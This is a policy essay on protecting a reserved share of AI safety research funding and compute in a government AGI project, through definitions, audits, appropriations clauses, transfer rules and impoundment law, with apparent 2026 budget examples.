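| Tests of the model's abilities during training | 40,000 | 19% |
| Interpretability work for the training team | 20,000 | 21% |
| Monitoring of the lab's own research agents | 40,000 | 25% |

The lab could defend every line item, since human-feedback training makes models follow instructions, tests can reveal dangerous abilities, and monitoring catches agents that misbehave. The base hasn't changed, and an auditor who checked the hours would find them correct. But the reported share has more than quadrupled, while the researchers who do the original safety work have the same number of chips as before.

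The three ways of deciding what counts as safety research would give different results for this lab. If any benefit to capabilities disqualified a project, the lab couldn't count most of the additions, though it might keep the monitoring and reach 10 percent. Under the publication rule, it would have to release the results of the human-feedback training for its next product, and it would probably refuse. A panel might accept the monitoring and some of the tests, depending on its members.

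Random sampling would also help. The disputed work makes up 190,000 of the 250,000 hours, so about 23 of 30 sampled projects would come from it. Anyone who read their descriptions would notice how much of the safety share was product development.

A simpler protection, borrowed from ordinary accounting, would be a law requiring a company that changes its definitions to recalculate earlier periods on the new basis. The lab would then have to report 25 percent for last year too, and the apparent increase would disappear. It could still claim to meet the minimum, so the legislature has to settle the definition before the percentage. If it picks 25 percent first and leaves the definition to a later rule, whoever writes that rule will make most of the decision.

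### Inside a classified program

A classified government program would be easier to audit in one way, because a single authority could count all its chips from its own purchase and power records. Its managers also wouldn't have shareholders to please, although a race with another country might pressure them just as much to understate capability work.

The publication rule would be ineffective in a state project, because officials could circulate results only among people with security clearances, most of whom would work on the same project. A team that used safety compute to find a faster training method would help its colleagues and might earn a promotion.

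Definitions would need extra care in a defense program, where "safety" could easily expand to include guarding the building, encrypting the model or making a weapon more reliable. Some of that spending protects the public, but none of it is research on whether the AI will do what people intend. Expert panels would be hard to fill because few alignment researchers hold security clearances, and those who do might already work for the program.

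Auditors could still verify the allocation in secret. Lifland considers public disclosure desirable but only independent verification necessary. Cleared auditors from an inspector general's office or GAO could examine the full logs and give Congress a short unclassified statement of the safety share, the error range and the number of unresolved discrepancies. They would have to know about every part of the program, because compartments closed even to most cleared staff would be an obvious place to use compute without logging it.

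The terms of METR's review suggest one useful rule for such a statement. Anthropic could redact confidential information, but METR kept the right to disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. A government auditor with the same right could at least warn Congress that the evidence for a reassuring number was secret. Members without access to that evidence would still be unable to check the number.

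Auditing would be harder under an international agreement, because neither country would let the other's inspectors read its logs. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting in May where more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed how outsiders could get reliable evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to the models or machines. One approach is recomputation, in which an inspector reruns part of a job and checks that the results match. Another is the zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement about some data is true without revealing the data. These methods could help establish which program ran on a chip and for how long, but someone who knew what the program did would still have to judge whether it was alignment research.

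## How US appropriations acts fix a budget line, and how agencies move money out of it

A percentage and a definition of safety research don't bind a federal agency until Congress puts them into law. Congress can write a reserved share in at least six places, and an agency can legally disregard a share written in some of them.

The table ranks the six from weakest to strongest. Most examples come from the yearly Commerce, Justice and Science bill, which funds NIST and the National Science Foundation (NSF). A committee report explains one chamber's version of a bill, and a joint explanatory statement explains the version both chambers agreed on. An account is a sum of money with its own heading in the act.

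| Where the number is written | What it does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authorization | Permits a later appropriation but supplies no money | $20M a year for CAISI in Obernolte's bill |
| Committee report | Tells the agency what one committee expects | House support for science education at NSF |
| Joint explanatory statement | Tells the agency what both chambers expect | "Up to" $10M for CAISI in 2026 |
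| Report table that the act gives legal force | Binds the agency to the table's amounts | $274.6M of local projects at NIST |
| "Not less than" clause in the act | Binds the agency to a minimum | $16.4M for trade enforcement against China |
| Separate account | Lets money leave only under a transfer law | NSF's science education account |

An authorization can set lasting rules for how an agency spends whatever money it later receives. The law that reserves research money for small businesses does this, and the founding act of a government AGI project could reserve a share for safety in the same way. However, a later appropriations act could override that rule in a single sentence.

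A table in a committee report becomes legally binding when the act clearly refers to it, as GAO accepts. Under the House Appropriations Committee's *H.R. 8845* (2026), for example, economic development grants "shall be for the purposes and in the amounts specified" in a table in the committee's report. But the bill lets NOAA, the ocean and weather agency, depart from the report's figures if it first notifies the appropriations committees.

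A "not less than" clause has much the same effect but is written into the act itself, so nobody has to work out which document the act refers to. Lawmakers use one when they expect the executive to underfund an office. In May, Representative Rosa DeLauro moved to guarantee at least $30 million for the Justice Department's Public Integrity Section, which prosecutes corrupt officials. The amendment failed 25 to 29, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Full Committee Votes* (2026).

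A separate account gives the most protection, but it holds a dollar amount, not a share. If Congress gave alignment research its own account, appropriators would have to recalculate the amount every year to keep it at a quarter of the program. A clause in the act can set a percentage directly. For example, the April version of the House bill (House Appropriations Committee, 2026) sets aside 6 percent of the money available from a fund for crime victims for grants to Indian tribes. The fund's yearly limit is $1.95 billion, so the clause would set aside up to about $117 million.

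### Why a number in a report does not bind

The leading case on report language arose from a dispute over a Navy fighter. In the mid-1970s, Congress gave the Navy $20 million to start work on a new fighter, as part of a much larger sum for research. In the conference report, lawmakers told the Navy to adapt the F-16, which the Air Force had chosen. The Navy picked a different design, which became the F/A-18. LTV Aerospace, which had offered a carrier version of the F-16, protested to GAO.

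GAO rejected the protest in 1975. The act appropriated a lump sum and did not specify which plane to buy, so the Navy had broken no law by disregarding the report. GAO reasoned that Congress must put any restriction on how an agency uses a lump sum in the statute itself.

The Supreme Court adopted that reasoning in *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993). The Indian Health Service had used part of a lump-sum appropriation to run a program for disabled children in the Southwest. Congressional committees had heard about the program for years and approved of it, but no act mentioned it. In 1985 the agency stopped treating the children so that it could use the staff in a national program, and their families sued. The Court ruled unanimously that the agency decides how to divide a lump sum, and that courts can't review that choice under the usual law on agency decisions.

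An alignment team paid from a lump sum would be in the same position as the children's program. Even if committee reports had praised the team for ten years, the agency could still close it and give its money to another project. The Court noted, however, that an agency that ignores Congress's expectations risks "grave political consequences". That risk is real because the same committees write the agency's next budget, but it depends on whether they care more about alignment than about the agency's other work.

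The rule also applies to maximums. The 2026 joint explanatory statement, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce Justice and Science bill*, calls for "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement and "up to" $10 million for CAISI. As written, NIST could follow both instructions while giving CAISI nothing. It could also give CAISI $28 million without breaking any law, since neither the minimum nor the maximum is legally binding. This freedom makes it easy to take money from a safety line, but it also lets a sympathetic agency add more.

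A dollar figure in a report helps Congress notice cuts. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* defines a "program, project, and activity" as any item with a dollar amount in an appropriations act or an accompanying report. Agencies covered by that bill must send Congress an operating plan within 45 days of enactment, which becomes the baseline for judging later changes. Congress can therefore see cuts to a safety team that has its own figure, whereas managers can halve the budget of a team within a $500 million "AI research" line without changing any figure that Congress tracks.

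### How long the money lasts

Agencies must commit money from the Commerce, Justice and Science bill by the end of the fiscal year unless an act provides otherwise. The House bill makes many exceptions. NSF would have until September 2028 to commit most of its 2027 research money, and NIST's research money would never expire.

One year is a short time for a new safety program. President Trump signed the 2026 act on January 23, 2026, nearly four months into the year it funded, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*. A program starting from scratch that day would have had about eight months to hire staff, write a call for proposals, review the applications and sign the grants. It would probably have funded the applicants who could complete the paperwork fastest.

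Money that never expires avoids that rush, but an agency can leave it unspent year after year, much as OpenAI could postpone the compute it had promised. Appropriators looking for savings may also cancel unspent balances. The House bill would cancel $75 million of NOAA's uncommitted money and $175 million at the Justice Department's main grant office. Two years is a reasonable compromise for research grants, since it gives staff time to choose projects but still sets a deadline.

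A continuing resolution, or stopgap, which Congress passes when it hasn't finished the yearly bills, can keep a new budget line from starting. It generally continues last year's funding rate and conditions, and it bars agencies from starting activities that had no money the year before. A safety share that first appeared in the 2027 bill would have no effect under a stopgap, however firmly worded. Negotiators can add exceptions, known as anomalies, but a small research program has to compete with disaster relief and weapons for one.

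### Reprogramming and transfer

Agencies can move money by reprogramming or by transfer. Reprogramming moves it between programs within one account, which an agency may do unless the law forbids it. A transfer moves it from one account to another, which an agency may do only if a law allows it. NIST has three accounts (House Science Committee, *Kratsios budget hearing charter*, 2026), and CAISI's money is in the research account. Giving some of that money to NIST's quantum physicists would be reprogramming, while moving some to the construction account to repair a laboratory roof would be a transfer.

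Section 505 of the April House bill sets the rules for reprogramming. An agency must notify the House and Senate appropriations committees 30 days before a change that does any of the following, among other things:

- starts or ends a program
- adds more than $500,000 or 5 percent to an existing program, whichever is less
- cuts a program's money or staff by 5 percent
- reorganizes or renames an office

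A 5 percent cut is $500,000 for a $10 million program such as CAISI and $12.5 million for a $250 million safety program. A project director could therefore take $12 million from the larger program without triggering the rule on cuts. The move would probably trigger the rule on additions, because some other program would receive more than $500,000. The director could avoid that rule too by spreading the money over 25 programs, each receiving less than $500,000 and growing by less than 5 percent. Acts from earlier in the decade set looser thresholds of 10 percent and required only 15 days' notice.

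The committees can object after receiving notice, but section 505 doesn't require the agency to wait for their approval. Congress would have trouble requiring their approval by law, because in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Supreme Court struck down laws that let part of Congress veto an executive decision. Agencies still usually back down when a committee objects, for the same reason they usually follow its reports. NIST followed the ordinary procedure when it sent the committees notice of a reorganization on April 8.

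Transfers have tighter limits. Under the House bill, NSF could move no more than 5 percent out of any account, and no account could grow by more than 10 percent through transfers. NASA's limits would be 10 and 20 percent. Under NSF's limits, the agency could transfer at most $12.5 million a year out of a $250 million safety account. If the same $250 million were a program within a larger account, the agency could redirect all of it after 30 days' notice. A drawback of the growth limit is that, in an emergency, NSF could transfer only $1 million into a $10 million safety account.

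A separate account is also easier to monitor. The House bill requires the Commerce Department, NASA, NSF and the Justice Department to report their unspent balances to Congress every quarter, but only by account. If safety research shared an account with other work, Congress might see that $400 million was unspent without knowing that $200 million of it was for safety research.

### The Defense Department and the border wall

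A state AGI project might well be part of the Defense Department, which has large computing budgets and experience keeping secrets. The department also has far more freedom than NSF to move money. Congress gives it a "general transfer authority" each year, which rose from $4 billion in 2019 to $6 billion by 2022. This limit covers the whole department, with no percentage limit on each account like NSF's, so in principle the department could use it to empty a $2 billion safety account.

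The department can use this authority only if the new use is a higher priority than the original one, meets an unforeseen military requirement, and is not something Congress has denied money for. The White House budget office has to approve the transfer, and the department has to notify Congress. By custom, the department had also asked the defense committees for approval before making large transfers.

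In 2019 President Trump tested those conditions. He had asked Congress for $5.7 billion for a wall on the Mexican border, and after a 35-day government shutdown Congress provided $1.375 billion. In March the Defense Department moved $1 billion into an account for fighting the drug trade, which could pay for border fences. Most of the money came from Army personnel funds that were no longer needed because recruitment had fallen short. The Democratic chairs of two House defense panels refused permission in writing. The department went ahead anyway, and transferred another $1.5 billion in May.

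GAO concluded in September 2019 that the transfers were legal, even though Congress had plainly not wanted to spend that much on a wall. GAO reasoned that Congress had limited wall money in the Department of Homeland Security's budget but had never refused the Defense Department money for this item in its own budget.

Environmental groups and border communities sued, and a federal judge blocked the spending. In July 2019 the Supreme Court voted five to four to let the spending proceed during the case, because the challengers probably had no right to sue over the transfer conditions. An appeals court ruled the transfers unlawful eleven months later, when contractors had already been building for most of a year. The Supreme Court set that ruling aside in 2021, after President Biden had stopped the work.

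The danger for a safety account at the Defense Department would instead be losing money to a transfer. A project director who wanted more chips could call a Chinese breakthrough an unforeseen requirement, and few people in the department would object. The committees' refusal would not stop the transfer. The researchers might have a stronger case in court than the environmental groups, because they would have lost money that Congress had set aside for them. But they would have to win before the director spent it.

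Congress can protect an account by exempting it from the transfer authority in the same act. The House bill already does this for local projects at NIST, whose money "may not be transferred for any other purpose".

### Notice in a classified program

Congress can control secret spending through a classified schedule of amounts. Yearly intelligence authorization acts refer to such a schedule, much as the House bill refers to its table of economic development grants, and it can bind an agency as firmly as a public table. For a secret project, reserving a percentage for safety may be easier than reserving a fixed sum, because Congress could publish the percentage without revealing the project's size.

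Fewer people learn of changes to a secret budget. An intelligence agency that wants to spend money on an activity Congress didn't specifically authorize generally has to notify the intelligence and appropriations committees and show that the activity is a higher priority. The Defense Department must notify the defense committees 30 days before starting a special access program, the category for its most protected work, and report on the program each year. For the most sensitive of these programs, the defense secretary can waive the full report and inform only the chair and senior minority member of each committee.

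Under such a waiver, perhaps a dozen members of Congress would know that an AGI project had moved its safety money. They couldn't discuss the move with alignment researchers who lacked clearance or use public pressure to reverse it, and some might have no staff with the technical background to understand its implications. A founding act could require notice to the full committees of any cut to safety funding, even when the rest of the program is under a waiver.

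### CAISI in the 2027 bills

The House bill would give NIST's research account $1 billion in 2027 but doesn't name a sum for CAISI, the federal government's AI testing center. It would assign $274.6 million of that money to "community project funding", which pays for local projects that individual members requested. Each project's amount would be binding, so a university laboratory funded this way would have a firmer claim on NIST's budget than CAISI would.

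Those projects also leave less money for everything else. Gates and Szakal put NIST's own laboratory programs at $725.4 million under the House bill, 14 percent less than in 2026. CAISI could still get the $28 million the administration requested, but NIST's managers would have to find the extra $17 million while cutting almost every other program. They would be under pressure to protect older laboratories, which have hundreds of staff and long-standing customers in industry.

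The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its version on November 12, along with four other bills. It would provide $1.1 billion for NIST as a whole, according to the committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. The House total is about $1.3 billion, or just over $1 billion without the local projects. The Senate committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* describes the money for NIST and other science agencies as support for American competitiveness in fields that include AI, a purpose broad enough to cover faster chips as well as safety tests.

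Representative Obernolte's bill would protect the center differently, by establishing it in law. The center has had no statutory basis so far. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the former AI Safety Institute as CAISI in June 2025, according to NIST, and a later secretary could presumably close it in a similar way. If Congress created the center by statute, only Congress could abolish it. The bill would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, Roll Call reported, and would limit how many "critical technical experts" it could hire. Obernolte proposed an amendment to remove that limit but withdrew it. In the Senate, S. 3952 has a subtitle on the center and AI testbeds.

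Even with a basis in law, the center would depend on each year's appropriation, and the process continues after Congress passes it. The president signed the 2026 act in January, but in June Gates and Szakal listed NIST's spending plan for that year as still under review in the executive branch.

Neither chamber's version is law yet. On September 1, Congress passed its first stopgap for fiscal 2027, lasting until December 11, after the midterm elections (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). By late November, senators were discussing another stopgap into February or March instead of finished bills (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). The administration wanted March 31, and House Republicans used that date in their proposal (Brumidi Group, 2026, *Appropriations Update*). Negotiators still had no deal on December 7 (Cohen, 2026,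 *BGOV Budget*).

A bipartisan measure released the next day would combine a new stopgap with two full-year bills, one for Congress itself and one for military construction and veterans (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open*, 2026). Neither is the Commerce, Justice and Science bill, so NIST would stay on the stopgap.

If that lasts until March 31, CAISI will have operated on its 2026 budget for half the fiscal year. NIST could shift some money to the center before then, since the limit in the explanatory statement isn't binding, but it wouldn't yet know its own total for the year. If a full-year act passed in April, the center would have six months to hire people with a budget that might have nearly tripled. It could keep any money it hadn't spent by September, because NIST's research money doesn't expire.

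### What the two chambers would do for NSF

The bills differ more over NSF, which pays for much of the basic computer science at American universities. The president asked for a cut of nearly 55 percent. The House bill would cut the agency by 20 percent, to $7.0 billion, according to COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026). The Senate committee proposed $8.8 billion, roughly the current level.

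For a reserved share for safety research, the protections in an appropriations bill matter more than its totals. NSF's science education directorate has its own account, which the House bill would merge into the main research account. According to AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026), the committee's report still "expresses support" for a range of education activities, but under *Lincoln v. Vigil* that support wouldn't oblige NSF to spend anything on them. Gerard's *Senate releases draft of bill and associated documents* (2026) reports that the Senate version keeps the separate funding and rejects the large cuts to research directorates.

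The administration also wants to eliminate NSF's directorate for social, behavioral and economic sciences. The House bill doesn't fund the directorate by name or protect it, so the agency could wind it down after giving notice. By contrast, the bill guarantees "not less than $119,071,000" for moving people and supplies around Antarctica. That clause may be there only because somebody asked for it and nobody objected, and it probably doesn't mean that the House values Antarctic transport above teaching science. An advocate of alignment research at NSF should ask for a similar clause, since praise in the committee report would leave alignment no better protected than science education is in the House bill.

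Neither version is final. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* warns that, without stronger guardrails, research agencies will remain vulnerable to the administration's attempts to delay and redirect their money. The group campaigns for science funding, but the House's treatment of the education account supports its concern about wording.

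### Drafting the clause

Suppose Congress gives a new AGI project $1 billion for fiscal 2028 and wants a quarter of it to go to safety. A first attempt at the clause might be:

> Of the amounts appropriated under this heading, 25 percent should be for AI safety research.

The word "should" only expresses a wish, so a binding clause has to say "not less than 25 percent shall be". The clause also needs to refer to a strict definition elsewhere in the act, because the term "AI safety research" is too loose.

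The base is also too narrow, because "under this heading" covers only this one account. It leaves out donated cloud credits and any chips bought through a construction account. With another $1 billion of chips bought through other accounts, the $250 million for safety would be an eighth of the total. The clause should cover all amounts available to the project from any source, and the act should explain how to value gifts.

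The project could still move the money afterwards. A ban on transfer and reprogramming "notwithstanding any other provision of law" would keep the Defense Department's general transfer authority from applying. The ban should continue if the project cancels a safety grant, or the director could sign grants in the spring and cancel them in the summer to free the money for something else. With those changes and a two-year life, the clause becomes:

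> Of all amounts available to the Project for fiscal year 2028 from any source, not less than 25 percent shall be available until September 30, 2029, only for safety research as defined in section 3. Notwithstanding any other provision of law, amounts so reserved may not be transferred or reprogrammed for any other purpose, including after the cancellation of any grant or contract.

This version stops the project from spending safety money on anything else, but doesn't require it to spend that money soon, or at all. The director could commit all $750 million of the capability money in October and leave the $250 million for safety untouched for two years, by which time the systems the safety team was supposed to study might be out of date.

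Fencing deals with the delay. A fence withholds part of one sum until the agency has done something else. Defense authorization acts often use one to get overdue reports, for example by letting an office spend only three quarters of its travel budget until Congress receives the document. Here the fence would hold back capability money until the project had obligated the safety money:

> *Provided*, That not more than 60 percent of the remaining amounts may be obligated until the Inspector General certifies that the Project has obligated at least 80 percent of the amounts reserved for safety research.

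The project could immediately commit $450 million of its $750 million capabilities budget. To release the other $300 million, it would have to commit $200 million to safety. This would give the director, who might otherwise neglect the safety grants, a strong reason to get them signed.

Somebody other than the director has to certify the figure. GAO would be the natural choice because it works for Congress, but the Supreme Court ruled in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress can't give the head of GAO a part in carrying out the law, and releasing money would probably count. That objection doesn't apply to an inspector general, who is part of the executive branch. But presidents can remove inspectors general, and President Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025. The best arrangement may be for the inspector general to certify the figure and for GAO to audit the certificate afterwards.

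A fence can lead a project to spend the money badly. The easiest way to commit $200 million quickly is to sign a few very large contracts, probably with companies that already work for the project. If there weren't enough good proposals, the whole capability side would press reviewers to approve bad ones. A lower threshold in the first year, perhaps 40 percent, would leave more time to find researchers. Congress could also allow a waiver for emergencies, but a project that believed it was in a race would claim an emergency every year.

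Another approach is to pay the safety money to an outside body in a single payment at the start of the year. The House bill uses this method for the Legal Services Corporation, a nonprofit that funds legal help for poor people. The government must pay the corporation's $268 million "in full as an annual installment" at the beginning of the fiscal year. An independent alignment institute funded in this way could take its time over grants, and the AGI project would have no safety money to delay or divert. But the institute's researchers would be outside the project and would need its permission to see the models.

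The clause also has to work when the budget is late. If fiscal 2028 opened with a stopgap, the project would run on the terms of the 2027 act. A new project might have no money until the full-year act passed, which would not harm the safety share, but an existing project could keep spending on capabilities for months before the new clause took effect. Congress could prevent this by putting the clause in the stopgap as an anomaly, or by applying the 25 percent to the whole year's money, including what the project spent before the full-year act. In the second case, a project that had already spent $500 million on capabilities would still have to spend $250 million of what remained on safety.

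With all of these changes, the clause would control how the project spent the money. The money might still not reach the project, because presidents have sometimes withheld funds that an act required them to spend.

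## Withholding money that Congress has appropriated

Officials can keep a safety share from reaching researchers by holding the money until the deadline for committing it passes. The legal term for holding back appropriated money, through action or inaction, is impoundment.

### The Impoundment Control Act of 1974

In the early 1970s, President Nixon refused to spend billions of dollars that Congress had provided for sewers, highways, housing and farm programs. The best-known dispute was over sewage plants. In October 1972, Congress overrode Nixon's veto of a clean-water law that authorized $11 billion for the plants over two fiscal years. Nixon told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to distribute no more than $5 billion. New York City, which expected a share, sued, and in *Train v. City of New York* (1975) the Supreme Court ruled that the law required the agency to distribute the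 full amount.

The Court based its ruling on the wording of the clean-water law and did not decide whether the Constitution lets presidents withhold appropriated money. The ruling also came more than two years after Nixon's order, long after a one-year appropriation would have expired.

Congress had already responded with the Impoundment Control Act. The law's premise is that the president must commit the money Congress appropriates unless a law lets him withhold it, according to GAO's *Impoundment Control Act*, a guide for the public. To withhold money, the president has to send Congress a "special message" proposing either a deferral or a rescission.

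A deferral postpones spending. The president can defer spending to prepare for contingencies, to save money when requirements change or operations become more efficient, or where another law specifically allows it. A deferral can't last beyond the end of the fiscal year. Disagreement with the program is not a valid reason, so a president who thought alignment research was a waste of money couldn't defer its funding for that reason.

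A rescission cancels the money, and the president can propose one for any reason, including policy. He may then withhold the money for 45 days while Congress considers the request. Recesses of more than three days don't count toward the 45, though Congress usually avoids such recesses by holding very short sittings. If Congress hasn't passed a rescission bill by the end of the 45 days, the agency gets the money back, and the president can't propose rescinding it again.

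Congress rarely approves these requests. The Rescissions Act of July 2025, which canceled about $9 billion for foreign aid and public broadcasting, was the first success under this procedure since 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act* (2025).

GAO reviews the president's messages and reports to Congress when officials are withholding money without having sent a message. It can also sue for the money's release. Before suing, it must explain the case to Congress and wait 25 days, counted the same way as the 45-day period. It sued in 1975 over housing money, and the case ended after the Ford administration released the funds.

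GAO does not treat every delay in spending as an impoundment. An agency may take the three months it needs to write a good call for proposals if it intends to spend the money, but it breaks the law if it delays because its leaders hope the money will expire. Outsiders may be unable to tell which is happening until very late in the year.

### The executive's case

The broadest argument for a power to withhold is constitutional. Congress sets the maximum the government may spend, but the president holds the executive power, which on this view includes judging whether spending the full amount still makes sense. Presidents have long acted this way. In 1803 Jefferson reported that he hadn't spent $50,000 appropriated for gunboats, because the Louisiana Purchase had made them unnecessary. Truman and Kennedy held back money for aircraft they didn't want.

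There is also a practical argument for letting presidents withhold money, and it applies well to AI. Legislators writing a budget in 2027 can't know which experiments will be worth running in 2028, and officials who must spend everything by September 30 will waste some of it. If a new result made half of a safety program obsolete, a president could reasonably want to stop the spending.

The historical examples offer less support for a presidential power to withhold money than they seem to. Jefferson's gunboat law allowed him to buy up to fifteen boats, so he did not violate it by buying none. William Rehnquist, the future chief justice, found no general constitutional power to refuse to spend when he was a Justice Department lawyer in 1969. Such a power would also let a president undo parts of a law he had signed, without a veto that Congress could override. In *Clinton v. City of New York*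 (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a law that gave presidents a limited version of that power. A president who finds that a program has become pointless can already ask Congress to rescind its funding.

The argument's strength may depend on the wording of the appropriation. It has some force for CAISI's "up to" $10 million but much less for a "not less than" clause.

The White House relies on a narrower argument for the "pocket rescission", a request sent so late in the fiscal year that the money expires within the 45 days. Roll Call's *Trump's funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026) reports the White House's position that the 1974 law allows such requests because it does not expressly forbid them. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's $4.9 billion 'pocket' rescission play heightens shutdown drama in Congress* dates the last use of the tactic before 2025 to 1977, under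 President Carter, which provides a precedent of sorts.

GAO replies that the law requires agencies to get the money back unless Congress passes a bill, and that no one can make expired money available to an agency. In *What is a "Pocket Rescission" and is It Legal?* (2025), it rejected the comparison with a pocket veto, which the Constitution provides for. GAO's reading seems better. Under the White House's reading, congressional inaction would let a program keep its money for most of the year but make it lose the money in August and September, which would be an odd rule for Congress to put in a law meant to stop impoundments.

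### The pocket rescissions of 2025 and 2026

At the end of August 2025, President Trump proposed canceling $4.9 billion in foreign aid that was due to expire on September 30. Aid groups were already suing over the administration's earlier freeze on the money. A federal judge ordered the government to spend it, finding no support in the 1974 law for the administration's position.

The administration went to the Supreme Court, where Solicitor General D. John Sauer argued that the order put the executive branch "at war with itself" (Defense One, 2025). He said officials had to look for recipients for the same $4 billion that the president was asking Congress to cancel. The position was awkward, as he argued, but the administration had created much of the awkwardness by waiting until August to ask.

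On September 26, four days before the deadline, the Court let the administration keep withholding the money. In a brief order, it found that the government had made "a sufficient showing", at that early stage, that the 1974 law did not allow the aid groups to sue. It also gave weight to possible harm to foreign policy. The Court expressly left the merits open, so it did not decide whether pocket rescissions are legal. But the money expired, so a later win for the aid groups would be worth much less to them.

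The administration used the tactic again on September 25, 2026, on about $810 million for health, education and other mostly domestic programs, with five days left in the fiscal year. The House had already left Washington until after the elections. Four days later, GAO repeated in decision B-338788 that the president may not force money to expire. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, dismissed GAO as "hyper partisan". The administration doesn't consider itself bound by GAO's opinions, and Roll Call judged that this one would have little practical effect unless GAO went to court.

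Susan Collins, the Republican chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee, was among those who condemned the move. *Administration Again Illegally Impounds Federal Funds*, from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the move also undermines what the government told the Supreme Court in 2025. The government had said that the 1974 law set up a dialogue between the branches, which private lawsuits would disrupt. That dialogue is hard to have when the House has gone home. The center adds that the law itself disclaims any effect on the claims of parties to impoundment lawsuits, which is probably the best textual reason to let grantees sue.

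Several groups did sue within days. Roll Call's *Court challenges mount over Trump's funding clawback* (2026) describes three cases:

- A group of states including California, Michigan and Maine challenged the whole cancellation.
- An association of education grantees sued over $24.9 million for students from migrant families.
- Housing groups sued over about $56 million for advice to home buyers and people facing foreclosure.

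The housing case moved fastest. The groups filed on September 29, and late on September 30 Judge Jia Cobb suspended the deadline after which the money would have returned to the Treasury. *US Judge blocks housing grant cuts while anti-DEI challenge proceeds* (Hood-Nuño, 2026) reports that she wasn't ready to rule on the broader request but didn't want the date to pass if the groups would permanently lose the funding. The government objected that a court can't override deadlines set by Congress, according to *Judge temporarily blocks Trump's efforts to cut $56M in housing funding*, by Chicago Sun-Times reporter Miller.

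Her order kept the money available but didn't require the government to give it to anyone. Besides their budget law claims, the housing groups argued that the administration was punishing them for their views, in violation of the First Amendment. Most researchers would lack that argument.

### Slow release, unspent grants and canceled awards

A pocket rescission at least produces a public document and a news story. Officials can get much the same result by being slow.

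After Congress appropriates money, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has to apportion it by telling each agency how much it may commit and when. Apportionment is meant to stop agencies from running out of money before the year ends. But OMB can also use it to release money in small amounts, or to hold most of it until the agency submits a plan that OMB likes.

OMB released money to the Institute of Education Sciences, the Education Department's research arm, so slowly that at the start of September 2026 the institute had only weeks to spend $180 million before it expired (Lieberman (2026), *Ed. Dept. Risks Letting $180 Million for Research Expire as Deadline Looms*). Research groups sued. Later that month, judges ruled against the administration in cases over withheld education research money and over canceled teacher-training grants (Lieberman (2026), *Trump's Education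 Funding Maneuvers Were Illegal, Judges Rule*). The institute said it would spend all the money, and a judge ordered it to report on its progress. A lawsuit can still put pressure on an agency, even after the Supreme Court's 2025 order, but an institute that has to award $180 million in a few weeks can't choose projects carefully.

The largest recent case in science funding is at NSF, which ended fiscal 2026 with more than $1 billion uncommitted, according to AIP's *The Week of Oct 5, 2026* (2026). It committed $6.4 billion in research funds, down from $8.3 billion the year before, and the number of awards fell from 8,647 to 6,218. The New York Times reported that NSF had withheld $1.4 billion, while an OMB document from August predicted that $1.7 billion would carry over. By these estimates, NSF held back between 14 and 24 percent of its annual research account of about $7.2 billion (Widder,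 2026, in *IMHO*).

NSF says it carried the money over to invest in agency priorities that match "broader administration initiatives". Nature had earlier reported that about $1 billion was for the Grand Research Challenges, a White House science initiative. NSF has two years to spend its research money, so none of it expired in September. If the agency spends it on research next year, this may be a lawful delay. But scientists who applied in 2026 lost their chance at it, and the explanation came late. In May, when there was still time to change course, it wasn't clear why NSF was limiting grants to some universities, as Garisto (2026) reported in *Top U.S. science funder slows research grants to universities*.

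The National Institutes of Health (NIH), by contrast, spent its entire budget of about $34 billion for outside research in 2026, despite a slow start. Noam Ross of Grant Witness, a group that tracks federal grants, attributes the differences between agencies to the restrictions and directions that Congress writes into appropriations bills. That may be right, but most of NIH's money is also available for only one year, so it would have lost whatever it didn't spend. Patients and hospitals also give NIH far more support than computer scientists can muster for their own field.

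An agency can also cancel a grant after signing it. Researchers who challenge a cancellation may now need two lawsuits, because the Supreme Court has steered claims for the money to the Court of Federal Claims. That court can award money for a broken agreement, but it generally can't order an agency to restart a program. Clark and King (2025), in *The 'deeply inefficient' legal path to fight Trump funding cuts*, describe states filing two suits over one canceled $7 billion solar program.

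Lawsuits over withheld money have had mixed results so far. In July 2026 a Massachusetts judge blocked the administration from ending billions of dollars in grants merely because its priorities had changed (Gillies, 2026, *Federal Judge Rules Trump Administration Can Not Terminate Billions in Federal Grants*). In August a federal appeals court upheld an order against freezing $20 billion in clean-energy grants, overturning a divided panel of its own judges that had ruled for the government (Law360, *DC Circ. Leaves EPA Grant Injunction Intact*). By then the recipients had been in court for about a year and a half.

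Canceling a grant does the most lasting damage after the appropriation has expired, because the agency generally can't spend the recovered money on a new project. A three-year alignment grant signed in 2028 would stay vulnerable to cancellation until it ends in 2031.

### Losing $170 million in twelve months

Suppose Congress gives a new government AI project $300 million for safety research in fiscal 2028, available for one year, and the appropriations act passes a few months late, as in 2026. The table shows one way the project could lose more than half of the money without anybody openly refusing to spend it until the last week.

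| Month | What happens | Total committed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October–December | A stopgap keeps existing programs going, but the new safety program has no money | $0 |
| January | The president signs the full-year act on the 23rd | $0 |
| February | OMB releases $30M and holds the other $270M until it approves a spending plan | $0 |
| March | The project submits its plan and writes a call for proposals | $0 |
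| April | The first call opens, for $30M only; OMB returns the plan with questions | $0 |
| May | Researchers apply | $0 |
| June | Experts review the applications; OMB approves the plan and releases $120M; a second call opens | $0 |
| July | The project signs its first grants | $30M |
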